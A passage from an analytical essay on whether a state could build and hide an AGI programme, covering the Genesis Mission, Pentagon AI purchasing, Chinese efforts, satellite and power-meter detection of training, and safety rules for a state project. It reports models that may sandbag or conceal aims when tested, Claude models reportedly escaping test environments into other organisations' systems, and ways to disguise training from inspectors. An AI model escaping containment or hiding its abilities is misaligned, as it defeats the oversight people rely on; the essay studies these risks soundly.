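The comparison with electricity is weak because a finished AI model, unlike a power industry, can be stolen. The model is a file, and anyone who copies it has nearly everything the training run produced. Training also requires a very large data centre, which a government can watch or guard much as it would a uranium enrichment plant. Both facts give a state reason to involve itself closely with the leading developers, but it doesn't have to take over the research, because it can send security staff and inspectors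 to a company without running it.

A government might also react too late. By the time officials are convinced, several companies and perhaps several countries could be close to AGI, and taking control of one laboratory would give the government only a short lead. A state project is still possible, but for these reasons strong military interest in AI is poor evidence that one will happen, and the record since 2024 is a better guide.

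### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a state-built AI programme. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, describes it as a national effort comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project. The order instructs the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, to connect the government's supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform. Researchers are to use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments.

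The Genesis Mission order lists fields such as manufacturing, biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, but does not mention AGI. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Darío Gil, the official in charge, stresses that the programme is about AI "for something", meaning science and engineering. The projects in ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) fit that description. They include a digital model of a fusion device, a method of extracting rare-earth elements and an assistant for particle accelerator operators.

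Many government documents on the programme now refer to "Super Intelligence", which can give a different impression. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, a later executive order directed federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Its use in these documents therefore doesn't indicate how capable the systems are.

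The Genesis Mission's funding is small by the industry's standards. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) lists commitments from more than fifteen agencies, including research awards, datasets and the use of facilities. Amazon plans to spend about $5 billion every eight days in 2026. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Defense Department expected to contribute over $200 million in the 2026 financial year and more than $1.3 billion in the next. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to their models, and the partners include Nvidia, Oracle and Anthropic.

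The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office, mainly to set up several AI supercomputers, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. Both chambers of Congress turned the request down. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that a Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil told FedScoop that a shortage of money was limiting the programme.

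The first new machine is Lux, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates it, describes it as the first major addition to the department's computing for Genesis. It opened to scientists in November 2026 with just over 4,000 AMD chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). AMD paid part of the cost, and only half of the computing time goes to Genesis. The peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is equal to

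2 × 10^19 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 per H100) ≈ 10,000 H100s

If Lux spent 100 days on a single training run, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, it would perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough to train GPT-4, but only about a seventh of the compute used to train Grok 4.

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has larger plans. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* describes two machines announced for the laboratory in 2025, Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Equinox with 10,000. In July 2026 the laboratory was asking companies how they might help build a centre with 100,000 processors. According to Smith's *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026), the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money. The table compares these machines with the figures given earlier,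 counting a Blackwell chip as a little over two H100s.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Lux, share for Genesis | 5,000 |
| Lux, whole machine | 10,000 |
| Solstice and Equinox, as announced | 250,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million |
| Crash programme | 27 million |

Even the announced machines would give the government about a seventh of the computing capacity that one company had at the end of 2025. They would be large enough for useful scientific models and experiments with training methods, but not for competing with the leading laboratories. Argonne also hopes to raise the first $6 billion for its centre from private investors, which a government preparing an Apollo-scale effort would not normally do.

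Part of the Genesis programme is military, and the agencies' list of problems for it includes faster design of weapons components. Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, will concentrate on classified AI development and advanced models. It will also get two supercomputers at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision, which Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, expects in 2027 and 2028. The agency has used some of the world's fastest computers for decades to simulate nuclear explosions, so the new machines are not a sign of an AGI project. However, outsiders can learn less about this military work than about any other work the American government has announced.

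### The Pentagon as a customer

The American armed forces get their most capable AI from companies. In December 2025 the Defense Department announced GenAI.mil, a website intended to give more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. The first was Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026. The site is for sensitive but unclassified work, such as planning, policy and logistics. The department also runs companies' models on its classified networks, including in Maven, an intelligence and operations system built by the software company Palantir.

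A dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, tested how much the department wanted a model of its own. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When the talks broke down, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in August 2026 a federal judge called the government's actions illegal and baseless. A second case was still before an appeals court in September.

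By then the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, its research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes his view that relying on any single model had been a mistake because the lead in AI changes so often, and his solution was to buy from several companies.

This is probably the best evidence on the third premise. If the department wanted to train its own frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in the world at the time, it had an excellent reason to start, because one of its suppliers had refused its terms and the replacements might one day do the same. Instead, it solved the problem in a few months by changing suppliers. A secret training programme could exist alongside these contracts, but the department didn't act as if it expected to have its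 own model soon.

Buying AI models instead of training them has drawbacks that could eventually make a military reconsider. One official told Vincent that Claude, on a computer at home, could do in twenty minutes what took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil did not let staff build agents or connect the models to their email. These limits came from the department's own rules and software, and would also have applied to a model trained by the government.

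### Shares and orders

In 2026 the Trump administration also considered taking a stake in OpenAI. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested the idea to the president in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI was in talks about giving the government 5% of its shares, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*, which cites a Financial Times report. When asked later about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump replied, "I might".

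The discussions were mostly about sharing the profits. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that the Treasury secretary wanted to put the shares into savings accounts for Americans, while the commerce secretary preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Most of the industry was unenthusiastic. The most likely model is the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In 2025 the government acquired about 9.9% of Intel's shares without a seat on the board. On those terms, the state would receive dividends from AGI but have no say in how a company built it.

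The government had more influence through orders and requests. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from foreign users, and it lifted the restriction after the company assured it that immediate fixes had already been made. OpenAI delayed the wider launch of a new model at the administration's request. A state can thus affect who uses a frontier model, and when, without owning or building anything. This reduces its need for its own programme, at least while the best developers are within its borders.

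### Chinese state programmes

China is the other state with the means to attempt a large programme, and its government has made some of its ambitions public. In 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan covers research, industry, education and defence, and relies on companies for much of the work.

In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the national and city governments support, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as GPT-3 had, but only some of them were active for any one token, so the model needed less computation than its size suggests. The institute is civilian and published a good deal about its work. The Chinese models that later attracted the most attention abroad, such as DeepSeek's, came from companies.

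The government also owns powerful computers. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, has led the Top500 ranking of supercomputers since June 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Its score of 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s is ten times that of ORNL's Lux. But the ranking measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations, and AI training mostly uses less precise numbers. Lux is 63 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit. If LineShine sped up by the same factor, it would match about 100,000 H100s, though a machine designed mainly for simulation would probably speed up less. A hundred thousand H100s is close to the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger and less than half a percent of the crash programme's hardware. No other big Chinese machine appears on the latest list, but entry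 is voluntary, so China may have others.

There is less evidence about the Chinese military. In 2024 researchers from several institutes, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool that answers military questions. They made it by adapting a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's publicly released model, with about 100,000 military dialogue records. Adapting a model in this way takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train one from scratch. Their choice suggests that these researchers, like the Pentagon, found it easier to start from a company's model than to make their own.

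Claims that China is running a Manhattan Project for AGI go well beyond this evidence. Aschenbrenner forecast that the Chinese Communist Party would probably start a formidable AGI effort. The American commission recommended a race to AGI, and critics complained that it had produced little evidence that anyone else was racing. Chinese policy documents, public supercomputers and subsidies show that the state wants to lead in AI. The United States wants to lead too, yet its efforts are far from a single project to build AGI, so this ambition does not show that China has such a project.

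No public evidence shows that any military, in China, the United States or elsewhere, has trained its own frontier model. The documented cases are purchases, adaptations of existing models and scientific computing. A successfully hidden programme would not appear in public records, so the weight of this evidence depends on how hard it would be to hide one.

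## Whether such a programme could stay hidden

A state can keep an AI programme secret to three degrees. It can hide the site, so that outsiders do not know the facility exists. It can hide only the purpose, so that outsiders can see the facility but do not know its use. Or it can hide only the capability, so that outsiders know the facility trains AI but not how good the AI is. Strictly, the argument's fourth premise needs only a hidden capability, because rivals who have watched a data centre being built can still be surprised by how good its AI is.

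### What a large site looks like from above

How easily a state could hide a site depends mostly on its size. The server described earlier draws 10,200 watts for eight H100 chips, or 1,275 watts per chip, so

100,000 chips × 1,275 watts ≈ 130 megawatts (MW)

before cooling. A real site gives a similar figure. xAI's Colossus in Memphis has about 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which comes to 150 MW per 100,000 chips. The table compares a site of 100,000 chips with the crash programme, on the same assumptions as before.

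| | 100,000 H100s | Crash programme |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 130 MW | 18.5 GW |
| Computation in 100 days | 7 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Compared with Grok 4's training | 1.4 times | 400 times |
| Share of the world's AI chips, autumn 2026 | 0.25% | about two-thirds |

The smaller site could repeat Grok 4's training in under 100 days, yet it would not stand out among the world's data centres. The crash programme would need about 140 times as much power.

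Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, and large AI data centres produce so much that their cooling equipment stands outside, on the roof or around the buildings. The Federation's study looked for cooling equipment, substations and generators in commercial satellite images of two sites.

At Colossus, the local power company had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and about 150 MW. A third was the same size as the larger one, so the study inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, and a later statement from the power company matched this estimate. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much rougher, at 200 to 500 MW. Aerial photographs taken in spring 2025 also revealed that xAI had 35 gas turbines at the site, although the permits covered only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

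The other site was a 100 MW data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken eighteen days earlier shows that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an outsider with a few images could tell that construction was months behind what the company had announced.

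Images are much less useful once the building is finished. They do not show the chips, and little changes outside except the number of cars. The Federation of American Scientists also considers images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. The study covered only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones often lack the recognisable features of larger ones.

Epoch AI has tried to map the largest data centres using satellite images, building permits and other public documents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how researchers count a site's cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the site's power use and computing capacity. The cooling estimate alone can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so a 130 MW site might be estimated at anywhere from 65 to 260 MW.

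In November 2025 Epoch AI's map covered about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. They had sold 16 million H100-equivalents by then, so the unmapped 85% came to nearly 14 million, half as many as the crash programme would use. Most of these chips were presumably in data centres that nobody was trying to hide and that Epoch AI, a small nonprofit, had not yet mapped. Still, a large site can evidently exist for some time without appearing on the best public map. Even at sites it has analysed well, Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses the computers, because AI companies rent capacity from other firms and sometimes keep the arrangement secret.

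### Chips, money and people

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that outsiders should concentrate on tracking AI chips and not count on finding secret data centres. Only a few companies can make the chips, so observers have few places to watch. If two governments agreed, inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none were removed. Inspectors would need less access if chips reported their own location, but engineers would first have to make the chips much harder to tamper with.

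Without inspections, outsiders have to rely on estimates, which can be rough. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, a range wide enough to hide thirteen sites of 100,000 chips each. But even 1.6 million is only 6% of the crash programme's hardware, so outsiders using this estimate could miss a dozen ordinary AI data centres and still rule out a Chinese programme on the American scale.

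The spending on a programme as large as Berg and Ho's would also be hard to hide. It would buy about $195 billion of hardware a year, and the best chips are already so scarce that other customers would notice who was taking them. A site with 100,000 chips would cost far less. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, cost $6.4 billion, and a rich state could probably find that much in its military budget without much public discussion.

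People may be the best source of information about a hidden programme. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that roughly tens of thousands of researchers matter for the most advanced AI. If a few hundred of them changed jobs and stopped talking about their work, colleagues and recruiters would wonder why. Intelligence services can also look for unusual hiring or for payments to rent chips. Scher lists eight measures against covert projects, starting with whistleblowers. Polygraph tests come near the end because scientists have not established that they work for screening.

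Scher thinks secret AI research would be harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical presence. Half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s, which draw about as much power as four or five electric kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more hardware, which makes it easier to detect, and a brute-force search would take even more. A state with good ideas could therefore hide its early research much more easily than one relying on hardware to make up for a lack of them.

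### The complex outside Beijing

Much can remain unknown about a site even when anyone can photograph it from space. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a huge military complex about 30 kilometres southwest of Beijing. Global Construction Review's summary, *China building ‘doomsday fortress’ 10 times bigger than Pentagon*, describes a site of 6 square kilometres with more than 100 cranes. Signs warned against photography and drones, and guards refused to discuss the project. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was "not aware of the details".

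A former American intelligence official told the Financial Times that the complex would probably replace the Western Hills, a Cold War command centre, as the main wartime headquarters. Military experts suspected that the excavations would hold bunkers for officials in a nuclear war. Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the American agency that interprets satellite images, was more cautious. Taiwan News quotes him as saying that he saw signs of several underground facilities but wanted more data. At that point, observers had seen no military presence on the site.

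Later pictures show the buildings' progress but not their purpose. Al Jazeera's *مدينة عسكرية قرب بكين.. صور ترصد توسع مجمع قيادي صيني ضخم* (2026) compares an image from January 2023, which shows villages and fields, with one from May 2026, which shows large concrete buildings in their place. Builders put roofs on several central blocks between January and April 2026. The number of cranes fell over the same months, so some of the work may be nearly finished.

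The suggestion that the complex is for AGI is speculation. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the site is big enough for a very large data centre, has a lake nearby for cooling and has an obvious excuse for heavy security. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there in what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review, but adds that a state with a covert AGI programme would try to conceal any evidence.

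That may be true, but it means the theory fits whether or not anyone sees a data centre. The size of the site is also weak evidence. Ajman's 100 MW data centre occupies about a tenth of a square kilometre, so the Beijing complex has room for sixty like it, but so does a big airport. One would also expect guards, tunnels and silence at a command bunker, so the pictures barely change the odds between the two explanations.

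Electricity use would be a better test. A hundred thousand H100s need 130 MW, and the equipment to power and cool them is hard to explain as part of a headquarters. China's supply of chips also sets a limit. The country had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A site with 100,000 would have used a twentieth of them, and one on the scale of the crash programme would have needed more than thirteen times the country's total.

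Intelligence services can also learn a building's purpose from sources other than images. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a blog on weapons policy, quotes a once-classified report on the headquarters of China's nuclear missile forces. The report identifies the headquarters, its command centre and a research institute on the north side of the road just outside, so whoever compiled it had a good idea of what the buildings were for well before the public did.

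### Detecting training with a power meter

Inspectors with access to a site's electricity supply might be able to tell whether it was training a model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose a method that relies on the rhythm of training. About once a second, in each training step, thousands of chips calculate together at full power and then exchange their results, which takes less power. The whole site's power use therefore rises and falls with each step. Chips that answer users' questions have no such common rhythm because they handle a changing mix of requests.

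The rhythm is not perfectly steady, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and an overheated processor or a congested cable can delay them all for hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency will therefore often miss it. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves, which can follow a frequency as it drifts:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds, and measure how strong each frequency is in each piece.
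2. Compare every frequency with the typical level in the same piece, so that a general rise in power does not look like a rhythm.
3. Find the path through the pieces that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump from one frequency to another.
4. Report training if the path scores higher than 99% of the paths from sites that are not running a large training job.

In simulations where the operator did not try to hide anything, this method detected at least 96% of training runs, however much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The meter can be quite basic, because two readings a second are enough.

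A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false alarm in 1% of them would mean about three alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results over a whole day, keeping the chance of ever flagging an innocent site to about one in a thousand. They then tested the method against eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of the runs within a day.

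That disguise also required more computing. In a small experiment on a real chip, training a model to the same standard took 93% more compute with the disguise than without it. If the figure held for very large models, which nobody has tested, the crash programme would need about 52 million H100-equivalents instead of 27 million, and about 36 GW of power instead of 18.5. The extra hardware and power needed to disguise the site's purpose would make the site itself much harder to hide.

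In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that inspectors would struggle to classify a chip's work by its power use if a well-resourced state was trying to mislead them. The new results are encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated data centres. They do cite an experiment in which a probe on a real chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. The meter detects a rhythm in power use, so other jobs with a regular cycle could also trigger it.

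Kimpson and colleagues looked for training in which all the chips work in step. There is no reason to expect a common rhythm from a brute-force search that tests its candidates separately, and the meter might show only a very large and fairly constant use of power. Inspectors would then need other evidence, such as the records Scher and Thiergart propose, in which a data centre accounts for its chips' time and inspectors re-run a sample of the jobs. All of this requires the owner to let inspectors in, so it is a way of checking a site they already know about.

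### OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model

A capability can stay secret even when everybody knows who owns the computers. OpenAI's mathematical work in 2026 is a partial example, because it published results from AI systems that nobody outside the company could use. In August it announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, which it called its next major model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of its public model Sol.

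In September OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Later that month, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the company said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training. It did not name the problems or say when it would publish the solutions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that some mathematicians complained because they could not check claims without proofs.

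In October, OpenAI released the proofs in 722 manuscripts with solutions to hundreds of open questions, but it still did not name the model or publish the prompts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company was working to release the model but had given no date. Mathematicians could now judge the model's work in their own subject, but they could not try it on anything else, so they had to guess how good it was at, for example, programming or designing weapons.

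Everything outsiders learned about the model came from OpenAI, which chose when to tell them, and it is hard to see how else they could have found out. OpenAI set the model 4,000 problems, and the successful attempts took about three hours each. If the failed attempts took as long, the whole set needed about 12,000 hours, which a thousand copies of the model could complete in half a day. Outsiders could not use satellite images or power readings to distinguish that from the ordinary work of a company with a billion users.

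The secrecy did not last long. The manuscripts came weeks after the September announcements, and Astra was available to the public by November. But OpenAI wanted customers and credit for its results. A military programme would want neither, and could stay hidden until it used the system for something outsiders would notice.

### A secret burst of AI research

A few months' secrecy would matter much more if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves in the meantime. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether a company could go through such a period without the public knowing. It concludes that this is somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry about.

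Governments and companies would have strong reasons to hide such a programme. A government might see the technology as a decisive military advantage and want to keep it secret, as governments usually do with such advantages. A company might fear that a foreign state would steal the system and use it to catch up, that competitors would speed up if they knew, or that its own government would step in. It might also care less about selling its best models if using them for research were more valuable.

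Progress of this kind would also be harder to notice than a building project. Most of the construction would be finished before the progress began, and a data centre running AI systems that do research looks much like one running AI systems that answer the public's questions. If AI systems did most of the work, fewer people would need to know about it. An employee who raised the alarm might sound like one more person exaggerating what AI can do. One commenter on the essay thinks a whistleblower would need proof, such as records of the system doing research by itself or extensive internal correspondence.

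The objections are mostly practical. Companies need investors, who like to see products and growing revenue, and they may need customers to use a model in order to improve it. Foreign spies are probably watching the leading laboratories already. The essay's rough cost estimates run from $70 million to $2 trillion. Its main case is $10 billion to $100 billion, which would be hard to raise without disclosing the purpose. Another commenter doubts the premise, expecting steadier progress and diminishing returns on extra intelligence. The analysis by Cunningham and colleagues gives that doubt some support, since they estimated that AI progress had not yet reached the point of speeding up by itself.

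A state would not have to worry about investors. Less than half a year of Apollo-scale spending would cover the main-case cost, but ministers, officials and budget committees would have to know something about the project. A state would also lack a company's ordinary reason for running an enormous data centre, unless it worked with a company that already had one.

How much the public missed would depend on the speed of progress as well as the length of the silence. Suppose a company normally releases a model every six months, and its research becomes four times as fast. If it keeps to the same schedule, each new model will represent two years of progress at the old rate. The public would see a sudden jump where people inside the company had seen steady improvement.

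Observers looking for a hidden capability could compare a company's computing capacity with what its public products seem to need. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* expects this to be very hard, because outsiders don't know how much computation a model takes or how much people use it. Scher suggests testing a developer's models for gains in ability that its known research does not explain. This could reveal undeclared work at a company that had agreed to the tests, but not at a secret programme.

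### The Manhattan Project

People who think a state could hide an AGI programme often have the Manhattan Project in mind. In 1943 the American government built a town that appeared on no map at Los Alamos, New Mexico. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes families arriving under code names and censors monitoring their contact with the outside world. At its peak the whole project employed nearly 129,000 people. Most of them did not know what they were building, and the American public found out only when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

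The Manhattan Project failed to stay secret from the Soviet Union. Joseph Stalin knew more about it than Harry Truman did as vice president. Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on Allied bomb research since 1941, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely followed that design.

Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov worked out, without any help from spies, that the American and British governments had made research on nuclear fission secret. He had searched foreign journals for responses to his own research on uranium and noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing about fission. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

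Flyorov's method would probably work less well on AI. He could learn something from physicists' silence because they had published freely until then, whereas AI companies already say little about their newest models. An observer today might learn more by noticing when well-known researchers stop publishing, speaking at conferences or answering recruiters.

The number of people who understand a secret can greatly affect how long it lasts. Suppose that each of them has a one in 1,000 chance of telling a foreign power in any year. If 100 people understand it, the chance that it survives for three years is 0.999^300, or about 74%. If 5,000 do, the chance is 0.999^15,000, or about one in three million. Nobody knows the true rate, and good security would lower it. AI systems that replaced most of the researchers would still make a secret easier to keep, because fewer people would understand it.

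Until then, a programme would need people who might not accept wartime conditions. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota. Background checks can take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China, which would complicate hiring for an American project. Satellites have also made secrecy harder since 1943. Commercial images now start at about $15 per square kilometre, so a picture of the entire Beijing complex might cost as little as $90, and a new town in the mountains would soon be noticed.

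### Hiding from the public and from a rival

A state could not hide the site of a full crash programme from the public for long. The power plants, building work and shortage of chips would attract attention even if nobody knew the reason for them. A site with 100,000 chips could escape notice for a year or more, especially in a country with little press freedom. Its purpose could stay secret for longer, because the public has no right to inspect a military building and may be unable to disprove an official explanation. The public mostly knows about AI capabilities from what developers publish. A government that controlled the developer could probably keep a major advance from its own citizens for months, and perhaps for years if it did not visibly use the advance.

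A rival's intelligence service would be much harder to deceive. It has better satellites than anyone can rent, and it can intercept messages, follow payments and recruit people inside the programme. A project on the crash programme's scale would give it thousands of leads, so it would almost certainly find the site and probably work out the purpose before the project was finished. It might well miss a single data centre with 100,000 chips, or mistake it for an ordinary one. But a machine of that size could carry out only a tiny part of the searches that brute force requires, so a state that hid its programme by keeping it small would need more efficient methods to make progress.

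Judging how far a programme has got is harder than discovering that it exists. After 1945 American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, and in July 1949 the CIA thought the first one would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month. A rival could make a similar mistake about AGI, with less warning. Building a bomb requires years of producing uranium or plutonium in large plants, while an AI system can improve a great deal in a few months without any change to the building that houses it.

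## Dangers of a secret programme and what might reduce them

A state that hides an AI programme from its rivals also hides it from most of the people who might notice a mistake. This matters more in a brute-force programme, because the builders can make the system without understanding it well.

### Systems that their builders do not understand

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks more hardware is bad on balance. Plentiful computers make brute force more likely, and he thinks that building an AI with less understanding probably makes it more dangerous. Engineers can design a system so that they know how it works, whereas a search keeps whatever scores well. Faster hardware would also bring machine intelligence sooner, leave society less time to respond when it came and make it harder to limit how much computing power the AI could reach. It would let small projects take part,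 and Bostrom expects them to care less about safety. He allows that a faster transition might leave a single group in control, which he seems to prefer to a contest among several.

Brute force adds another problem, because the safety test becomes part of what the search selects for. Suppose every candidate is dangerous and the test wrongly passes one in 1,000. A team that builds and tests a single system has a 0.1% chance of approving a dangerous one. If a search goes through 5,000 candidates and keeps any that pass, the chance is over 99% (1 − 0.999^5,000). When some of AutoML-Zero's programs passed their tests with a faulty formula, Real and colleagues could find it by reading the code, but nobody can read a network with billions of parameters that way.

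*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) largely concedes that people don't understand today's openly developed systems either. New abilities can surprise a model's own developers. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and might deliberately do badly or conceal their aims. Anthropic has acknowledged that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible.

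Accidents in 2026 support the reply. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

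Poor understanding is therefore not unique to states or secret programmes. Still, engineers have had years of experience with weaker language models, while a blind search could produce a capable system unlike any that people have handled before. Because the companies disclosed their accidents, other developers could check their own models for the same fault. If a secret programme had the same accident, nobody outside would learn from it, and its staff might never hear about a fault that another secret programme had already found.

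### Safety rules for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance about how the American government could run an AGI project more safely, without taking a position on whether it should run one. The resulting plan starts from the uncertainty about alignment, or getting an AI to behave as its developers intend. The project would keep measuring how hard alignment was, and its leaders would have to be willing to give up on building AGI quickly.

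Engineers would report on their models every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous, and whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. OpenAI's safety policy already used a factor of two, Anthropic's a factor of four and Google DeepMind's a factor of six. Counting only the 400-fold increase in compute from Grok 4 to the crash programme, the compute rule would require eight reports with OpenAI's factor, four with Anthropic's and three with Google DeepMind's.

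Some dangers could appear between reports, so the plan includes an emergency stop:

1. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, can tell a duty officer to halt a training run. The officer has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within about an hour, whoever asked for the halt explains it to the project's audit and risk teams.
3. If the danger looks credible, the matter goes within hours to the project's board and a senior government official.
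4. The board decides whether to extend the pause. Before training resumes, the engineers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below an agreed limit.

Toyota similarly lets any worker on a production line stop it. American nuclear regulators expect something like a safety case from reactor designers, who must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

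The engineers would also need a safety case at ordinary checkpoints: before and after the main training run, before the project used the model for its own research, and before the model got access to more systems or data. Work could continue past each checkpoint only if a supermajority of the board voted to allow it.

The board would consist of civilian experts, and Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding. That would make it stronger than its historical models. In 1945 four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they weren't full members and nobody had to follow their advice. The board that now oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants can demand access and a reply to its recommendations, but the Energy Department may reject those recommendations.

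The plan also separates people whose interests might conflict. One team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and others would decide what to do about it. An intelligence office would follow foreign projects independently of the builders, who might otherwise exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious.

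The plan also limits how far AI may speed up the project's research. If AI made research thirty times as fast, a team of ten reviewers would have to grow to 300 to check everything as thoroughly.

Most of these measures would cost little compared with the hardware. But nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed the rules would have to stop until the science advanced. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and thinks the project should prepare for long pauses. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to beat a rival would find such pauses very hard to accept, and the pressure on it to overrule the board would be greatest when the board was most needed.

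The rules also don't suit every degree of secrecy. Congress could hardly create a powerful board by public law without revealing that the project existed. A government could adopt the whole plan and still keep its models' capabilities secret, but one that wanted to hide the site or its purpose would have to give up some of the best safeguards.

### Who can check a classified programme

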